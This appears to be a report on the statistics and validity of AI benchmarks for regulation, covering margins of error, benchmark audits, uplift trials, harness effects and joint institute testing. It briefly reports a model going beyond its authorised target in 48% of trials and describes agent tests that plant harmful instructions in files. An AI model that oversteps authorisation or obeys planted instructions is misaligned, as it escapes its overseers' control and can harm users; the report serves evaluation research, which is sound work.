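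The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple formula assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, that a question is equally hard for all models of the same ability, and that nothing else links the answers. A developer that trains on some questions breaks the second assumption, because those questions become easier for its model alone. Evaluators can check some assumptions against the data, and NIST notes that these checks can expose problems in a benchmark's design.

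Estimates of difficulty are most reliable when many models have taken the test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted a related formula to the answers of 1,000 models to 14,042 questions. Two random groups of 500 models gave almost identical difficulty estimates, with a correlation of 0.99. But the models covered only 50 combinations of base family and size, so the estimates might not hold for an unfamiliar kind of model. Wang warns that a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal when answers vary a lot between attempts. A regulator testing five frontier models on 100 questions would have this problem.

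*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a Bayesian version of these models that can work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. This suits agentic tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The method starts from a prior, a stated assumption about which scores are plausible, and updates it with the results. With so few results, the prior can noticeably affect the estimate, so a compliance rule would have to specify the prior before anyone ran the test.

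The rule would also have to specify how to combine scores from different parts of a test. In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Its overall score is about 78% if every question has equal weight, but about 66% if the coding and reasoning scores have equal weight.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 76% on tests of 300 questions. Their standard errors are about 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

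√(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 3.4 points

The 95% interval for A's lead therefore runs from about −2.6 to 10.6 points. It includes zero, so A's lead could easily be due to chance.

If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison removes some of the luck. Miller gives the formula as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. It is high when they tend to get the same questions right and wrong. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.6. A's lead is now statistically significant, although neither total has changed.

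Model A has 240 correct answers and B has 228. If their results have a correlation of 0.7, A alone is right on about 22 questions and B alone on about 10. If their results are independent, those counts are about 58 and 46. A lead of 12 is strong evidence when the models disagree on only 32 questions, but weak evidence when they disagree on 104.

A correlation of 0.7 is at the favourable end of the usual range for frontier models, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts at 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.5, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 8.7 and includes zero again. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. So a four-point lead on 300 questions, with one answer to each, will often be inconclusive.

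Asking each question several times can make much smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect between two models scoring around 50% is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repetition helps this much because random variation in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

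A test can still be too small. Miller calculates that evaluators need about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time, even if they pair the results and the answers don't vary at random. Few tests of dangerous capabilities are that large.

### Why question-level results are worth more than totals

Anyone who has both developers' results for each question can calculate the correlation between the two models, run the paired comparison and check the margins of error. Wang did this as an outsider, using data that benchmark maintainers had released. Total scores alone are not enough to calculate the correlation. If a question is repeated, developers would also need to report every answer, since an average for each question doesn't show how much the answers varied.

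This kind of disclosure needn't expose a held-out test. A paired comparison requires only a question number and a score for each answer, so a testing body could publish a table of these and keep the wording secret. But the question numbers have to match across companies, and evaluators who make their own splits of a benchmark, as the Network advises, may have few questions in common.

Pairing doesn't remove the effect of different harnesses, so a statistically significant lead may still come from a better harness rather than a better model.

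### Clustered questions and repeated runs

The standard formulas assume that every question provides independent information. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same question translated into several languages. A model that makes an error in interpreting a passage may get every question about it wrong.

Miller found that allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on fewer than 600 passages. The test is therefore about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. Laboratory questions with several parts and cyber tasks that share a piece of software could have the same problem. Disclosure should therefore include which questions belong to the same group, because outsiders can't make the correction without that information.

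Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Someone who runs 100 questions ten times has 1,000 answers but not 1,000 independent observations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, points out that treating the answers as independent makes the standard error too small. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, this mistake would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the true 3.2.

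Developers handle repeated runs inconsistently. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic switched between averages of 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, and that many of OpenAI's results don't include the number of trials. Moving from 5 to 10 trials changes only the precision of the average. OpenAI also took a majority vote over 64 answers for one model on AIME, a mathematics test, and over 8 for the next. A majority vote measures something different from an average, because a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time can get it right nearly every time when its answers are put to a vote.

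Comparing many models is another source of false findings. Scale AI's test of roughly 30 models on DualChem would allow about 435 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about 22 pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level. The *evalci* library corrects for this across all pairs, including those an author might prefer not to report. An official league table would need a similar correction.

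### A threshold at 50%

Suppose a rule treats any score below 50% on a dangerous-capability test as low risk, and a model's true success rate is 52%. On a test of 100 questions, the model will score below 50% by chance about 31% of the time. In three independent tests with fresh questions, it will do so at least once about 67% of the time. (These are exact binomial figures. The usual bell-curve approximation, without a correction for whole numbers, gives 34% and 72%.)

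A developer that could choose which test to file would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of avoiding the duty. Testing many variants of a model and reporting the most convenient one would give it a similar advantage. The rule must fix the number of tests in advance and specify how to combine their results. The table shows how often each method gives the wrong result for this model and for one with a true rate of 48%.

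| Result that counts | Model at 52% passes as low risk | Model at 48% fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 31% | 38% |
| Lowest of three tests | 67% | 6% |
| Average of three tests | 23% | 26% |
| Highest of three tests | 3% | 76% |

The two error rates for a single test differ because a score of exactly 50% counts as a failure. Of the three-test methods, only averaging reduces both error rates, because it uses all 300 questions. Choosing the highest or lowest score reduces one error rate but increases the other.

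The rule must also specify how to treat a score close to the threshold. Luettgau and colleagues ask whether, with a threshold of 25%, a score of 24.9% would be harmless and 25.1% risky, and conclude that a score without its uncertainty can't settle such cases. A score with an uncertainty interval can, but only if the rule specifies whether a score counts as above or below the threshold when its interval includes it.

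If the developer bears the uncertainty in the score, the model avoids the duty only when the whole 95% interval lies below 50%, which on 100 questions requires a score of 40% or lower. If the public bears it, the duty applies only when the whole interval lies above 50%, which requires a score of at least 60%. For scores from 41% to 59%, this choice determines whether the duty applies.

When the possible harm is severe, there is good reason to make the developer bear the uncertainty in a test result. A developer that benefits from uncertainty has an incentive to run a small test with a wide interval, but if it has to rule out a dangerous result, it has an incentive to pay for more questions. With 1,000 questions, it could pass with a score just under 47%. However, some harmless models will fail, and smaller companies may struggle to pay for a larger test. Where a false alarm would be expensive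 and the harm limited, a legislator could reasonably make the public bear the uncertainty instead.

The method for calculating the interval matters too, especially for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests and found that the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model solves none of 20 dangerous tasks, the standard method gives a margin of error of zero, which greatly overstates how certain the result is. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, puts the upper limit on the model's true success rate at about 16%.

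### Errors that more data can't correct

A confidence interval covers only the sources of error that someone has measured. When a language model grades the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions can shift the score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the data grows, because more data narrows the interval without removing the judge's error. Messing's correction, which includes these sources of variation, kept the coverage at 95%. Evaluators can make such a correction only if they vary the judges and instructions.

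A poor choice of test is harder to correct because the fault doesn't appear in the scores. Construct validity depends on evidence from outside the test. Lengthening a multiple-choice virology test from a hundred questions to ten thousand would make the score far more precise, but the test would still measure only what a model knows.

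## Audits of benchmarks: errors, validity and saturation

In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks found faults in at least 16%, about 30% and 42% of their questions. OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, audited its own mathematics benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the old code, and must write its own fix that passes hidden tests. The projects' programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail.

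In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported in February 2026 that many faults had survived this review.

For the new audit, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For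 example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three. The remaining seven had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing those where overly strict tests were most likely, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, but the audit did not examine the remaining 362. Some of those may have tests that accept bad solutions, since that fault would turn up mainly among problems that models pass.

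If no model could fairly solve the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so readers could have mistaken the benchmark's limit for a slowdown in AI progress. OpenAI also found signs of contamination. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

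### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests before a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were found to be broken. In the second, five engineers assessed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

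The engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the filter's analysis, but they could use it afterwards, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 482 tasks are sound by the engineers' count, so the model must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. For about 69 tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete solution, so the model could have passed those without fully solving them. At least 36 other passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as a test for something the instructions didn't mention. The score doesn't show whether the model worked out the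 missing requirement from the surrounding code or saw the original fix in training.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems that usually take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI once gave a random sample of them a second review and estimated the error rate at about 1 in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would now check them.

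Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the total. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

The earlier sample was random, so a biased choice of problems can't explain the jump from 5% to 42%. The first reviewers probably missed errors that the AI-assisted review caught, although a small sample or a broader definition of error could account for part of the difference. OpenAI also found that AI models now make it practical to check a benchmark in depth, which used to cost too much. A regulator could reasonably require such a check before adopting any test. For a held-out test, the regulator would have to run the checking model where no developer could keep the questions.

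The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to posts by Epoch relayed in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty version would therefore have worked nearly as well for choosing the best model. Errors matter more when a rule sets a threshold score. Suppose 30% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test are impossible to pass, and a model solves 65% of the sound ones. It scores 45.5% and falls below a threshold of 50%, which it would exceed if the impossible tasks were removed.

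### Construct validity

A benchmark with no faulty questions can still measure the wrong thing. In 2024, *BetterBench* gathered best practices for the whole life cycle of a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing.

The review started with 46,114 conference articles and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it is supposed to measure, which tasks represent that ability, how the makers score the answers and what they conclude. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and a model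 gets a point if its answer exactly matches the key.

| What the makers of the benchmark did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

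Of the definitions the makers did give, 47.8% were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate, because reviewers often had to use judgement. Two people who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

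- define the ability, and say what the definition leaves out
- keep other skills, such as following an awkward answer format, from affecting the score
- choose questions that represent the whole range of the task
- explain the limits of any questions reused from elsewhere
- check for contamination and keep some questions hidden
- report the uncertainty in scores and use statistics to compare models
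- study the mistakes that models make
- justify the claim that the test measures the ability

The third and fourth matter when a benchmark uses questions from a human exam. AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

The review covered conference papers from 2018 to 2024. It left out tests that companies released without peer review and tests published in specialist venues, so it probably excluded many tests of biological and cyber risk. Those tests may be better or worse than the ones in the review.

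### Checking labels against results

One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests with the same label rank models in the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

Capability tests mostly ranked models similarly, but the rankings from two tests with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", were about as similar as those from two tests with the same label. A "reasoning" score therefore added little to a "knowledge" score. Safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two tests' rankings was often close to zero or negative.

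The grading method also had a strong effect. Tests graded by a language model tended to resemble one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

BBQ is labelled a test of social bias, but its scores can also reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

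Benchmarks may agree weakly because "bias" and "refusal" each cover several different behaviours, so weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad. But it means that a law requiring "a recognised refusal benchmark" would let each developer pick the one that ranks its model highest. The law, or a regulator acting under it, would have to name the test.

### From a biology score to laboratory work

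For dangerous capabilities, the most important validity question is whether a high score means the model would help someone do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this link in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They chose models that did well on biology question benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and measured how much the models helped beginners with practical work.

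The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

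Four people with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five (6.6%) in the internet group. On its own, this result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

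Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. Combining all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because completion rates were so low, and it therefore deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

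Several things may explain why strong benchmark scores brought so little practical success. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Some of the necessary skill is physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

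The trial shows that high scores in mid-2025 did not guarantee beginners a large advantage in the laboratory, but it can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available on 7 and 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August. Later models may make fewer errors, and people may have become better at using them. The trial also didn't test trained scientists, who are better able to spot bad advice. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, which made their work easier than a real attempt would be. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

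The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so it had limited room to influence the result.

A repeat with current models would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. This would give it an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. Counting the steps people complete, as well as whether they finish, would give more information from the same number of participants.

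### DualChem

DualChem, released in October 2026, was the first benchmark from Scale AI's partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop, the two agreed to work together in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Experts selected the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and compound synthesis.

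Scale measured the models' accuracy, which reached about 67% at best, and studied whether they recognised dangerous questions. The models and the experts often disagreed about how serious a question was. Even when a model recognised that its answer might have harmful uses, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

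Accuracy and caution need separate scores. If refusals counted as errors, a knowledgeable model that refused a third of the questions would look less capable than it is. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without results from chemists and beginners on the same questions.

Showing that DualChem predicts harm would require more evidence. Researchers would first have to give beginners models with different DualChem scores and see whether beginners using the higher-scoring models did better at practical chemistry. They could use harmless tasks that require the same skills, and NIST's draft guide to uplift studies would help with the design. A trial of one model couldn't show whether help increases with the score. A trial with five models and an internet group, with 320 people in each of the six groups, would need 1,920 participants. The researchers should then use the scores to predict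 the results for a new model before testing it. Even a successful prediction would concern only ability in the laboratory, since actual harm also depends on intentions and access to materials.

OpenAI released MedChemBench, a test of 99 problems in drug chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, but OpenAI said that such results don't show that models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). Scores also differed widely between tasks, which the total doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% for reconstructing molecules but only about half the credit for selecting compounds.

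The same caution applies to a score that suggests danger, but a regulator can't always wait for a trial with thousands of participants. It could reasonably let a high DualChem score trigger closer testing, as long as nobody treats the score as proof that the model makes chemical weapons easier to produce.

### Saturation

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was saturated about fourteen months after its launch. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. Astra's score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems Epoch keeps private. The launch score came from the first version of the tier and Astra's from the second, but Epoch had changed or removed only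 19 of the original 50 problems, so the corrections can't explain most of the increase.

Biology tests are partly saturated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from many models' answers. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a set of harder ones still distinguishes between models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

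An average over all the questions can hide progress on the hard ones. Suppose every model answers 70 easy questions correctly, and a new model answers 20 of 30 hard questions correctly where the previous one answered 10. The total score rises only from 80% to 90%, although the score on the hard questions doubles. A testing body should therefore report results on the hard questions separately and begin to replace the easy ones before models reach the maximum score on the whole test.

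### Keeping a required test usable

Rules that depend on a benchmark need a plan for replacing it. If benchmarks were replaced every two years, both SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath's Tier 4 would have been out of date well before their successors arrived. A yearly schedule would suit Tier 4 better, but SWE-bench Pro would still have needed replacing sooner. A regime could combine a regular replacement date with an automatic trigger, such as the best model reaching 80% on the questions known to be sound. Its testing body would need to build and audit the next version while the current one is still in use, so that it is ready in time.

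Every result should include the version of the test, because "FrontierMath Tier 4" can refer to 50 problems or to a corrected set of 43. Epoch records the changes between them and still provides the first version. If a law referred to a benchmark by name alone, developers could argue about which version applies.

Changing the version of a benchmark also changes what a threshold means. If models that scored about 50% on the old version score about 60% on the new one, a threshold of 50% should become 60%. To find the equivalent threshold, the testing body has to run the same models on both versions, keep some questions in common, or do both. According to backlist, Epoch has retested a selection of well-known models on the second version of its benchmark. Of the original 350 problems, 203 remain unchanged and could also link the two sets of scores. The testing body has to make the link before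 the old version is saturated, because if every model scores 98% on it, there is no way to tell where its 50% mark falls on the new one. The shared questions must also stay hidden, because a developer that trained on them would make the new version look harder than it is.

Some faults must be dealt with before the next scheduled change, so someone needs the power to suspend a test. OpenAI could stop using the two SWE-bench tests and advise others to do the same, but no other developer had to follow. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks. Its evidence against them is detailed and persuasive, but another company could use a similar audit to drop a test on which its model did badly. Epoch AI's position is also complicated because, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath questions and can see all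 but 50 of them, along with their solutions.

The power to withdraw a test should therefore belong to a named body that neither develops frontier models nor depends on developers for its funding. It would publish its reasons and decide what happens to results that developers have already filed. If only some questions are faulty, it could remove them and recalculate every score, provided developers have filed their results question by question.

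## Repeated tests of one model under different conditions

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark published two main scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the games were the same for both scores, and nearly all of the gap came from the harness.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out what each move does and what the goal is. The score depends on the share of games the model finishes and on how many moves it needs compared with human players.

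ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the record of a game when it grows too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

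| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. The gap between the harnesses therefore ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort, so adding a fixed amount would not convert scores from one harness to the other. The Provider Adapter's best run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

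OpenAI had made the case for its own settings five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains why the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had puzzled the company. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

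OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with these features and sells them that way. A score obtained without the features gives little information about what a customer or an attacker could do with the product. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness because it wants to compare all models through one interface, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It can also see the notes, but not the reasoning that OpenAI's service preserves.

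The Standard harness treats every model identically, but it may put some models at a greater disadvantage than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more than one trained to write good notes. The Standard harness is still the better choice for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter is better for judging what Astra can do in use.

Readers can easily mix up scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

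### The Network's joint tests

Government institutes have run joint tests to learn how much test conditions matter. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has organised three of these exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which the Network (2024) calls a "proof-of-concept". They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before the Network's first meeting in November 2024.

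The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it with six other members, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third and largest exercise covered agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the Network's ten members took part. The United States did not take part, although the exercise used a version of a cyber benchmark that the American centre had adapted. The institutes withheld the models' names because they wanted to study the testing methods rather than rank the models.

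One half of the exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent could pass, for example, by refusing a malicious request or ignoring a harmful instruction planted in a file. Singapore ran the main tests, and the institutes split the transcripts by language to grade them. The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

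Two AI models judged the same transcripts as the human graders and often disagreed with them. Depending on the language, one model reached a different verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, though in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. If one country relied on human graders and another on an AI judge, they could report different pass rates for an agent that behaved identically in both.

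The UK institute led the other half, on cyber tasks. It ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The tests used two openly available models, called E and F, and two benchmarks on which a model must find a hidden string of text by breaking into a system or examining files. Intercode has 79 such tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder ones.

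The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts at each task, a temperature (randomness setting) of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python code. They then changed one setting at a time, except in the prompt tests, which used a temperature of 1.0 throughout.

### What changed the scores

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. In the prompt tests, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode tasks but only 11% of Cybench tasks with the original prompt. Most changes to procedure had comparatively small effects, which surprised the institutes. Two alternative prompts lowered Model E's Intercode score to about 62% and 63%, and the institutes found no significant effect of the prompt across both benchmarks in their statistical model.

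As temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% of its original value, while Model F's barely changed. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its analysis consistently attributes the decline to E.) A likely reason is that Model F had two other settings that limited random word choices and Model E did not, so the same temperature didn't produce the same amount of randomness in both.

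Doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, although Model E had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The model tended to repeat plans that had already failed, and it used the extra tokens only to keep doing so. Stronger models may use the extra tokens better. The Network's July guide refers evaluators to work by the UK institute in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. A limit that is high enough for one model can therefore be too low to show what a stronger model can do.

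The institutes also estimated the effect of smaller token budgets without rerunning the tests. They recorded how many tokens each successful attempt had used, and counted the attempt as a failure at any limit below that number. This gave a score for every budget up to the original limit. The method assumes the model would have worked in the same way under a tighter limit, which may not hold for an agent that can see how much of its budget remains.

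How evaluators combined repeated attempts affected scores much more than the token limit did. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Those tasks count as solved if one success in ten attempts is enough, but not if the model must succeed every time, so the same transcripts produce scores 57 percentage points apart under the two rules. For Model E, the difference is 49 points. Average scores became more precise over the first five attempts but gained little precision from the next five.

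When the institutes removed the tool for running Python, the agents usually found another way to run it, so their success rates fell only modestly. But their token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. An evaluator who removed the tool and imposed a tight token budget could see a much larger fall in success rates.

The environment can also lower a score by accident. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A stronger model might have worked around many of these faults, but two institutes with differently configured computers could still get different scores from the same model.

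Safeguards are another condition that can affect results, because a refusal counts as a failure on a capability test. They also complicate tests of behaviour. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on a difficult or impossible task, and that Astra never did. It does not specify whether Astra was also tested without safeguards. If Astra had safeguards that Sol lacked, some of the improvement came from them and not from the model.

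### Which settings the institutes agreed to fix

After the exercise, the institutes suggested choosing settings for each model, rather than using one set of values for everyone, by trying several on a few representative tasks. They suggested setting the token limit high enough that more tokens would not help. They also advised evaluators to check that every task can be solved in the test environment.

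*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guide from the Network (NAAIMES), likewise fixes the scoring but not the settings for producing answers. The temperature results support this choice, since a high value worsened one model's performance and barely affected the other's.

The Network planned to work on further best practices for agents after its July meeting in Seoul, according to AISI.

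### What Inspect standardises

Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, makes it easier to repeat a test under the same conditions. It provides common code for sending questions to a model, handling errors and keeping logs. Companies' services use different formats for messages and tool calls, and in the joint exercise the UK institute suggested code that translated these into Inspect's format. An evaluator can then replace one model with another without rewriting the whole test.

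The common log format also lets evaluators who get different scores compare the instructions, the tool calls and the grader's decisions line by line. With separately written software, they would first have to find out whether the difference came from the model or from an error in their code.

But a shared framework leaves most of the choices described above to the evaluator. Two organisations could both correctly say that they ran Cybench in Inspect, even if one allowed a single attempt with safeguards on and the other allowed ten attempts with safeguards off. The framework also cannot record everything that happens on a company's servers, where the provider may run a compressed version of the model.

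The American centre found a similar gap in a benchmark's documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre had been running SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems that OpenAI later stopped using, with internet access, while others ran it without. The documentation did not clearly specify a configuration, so the centre discovered the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

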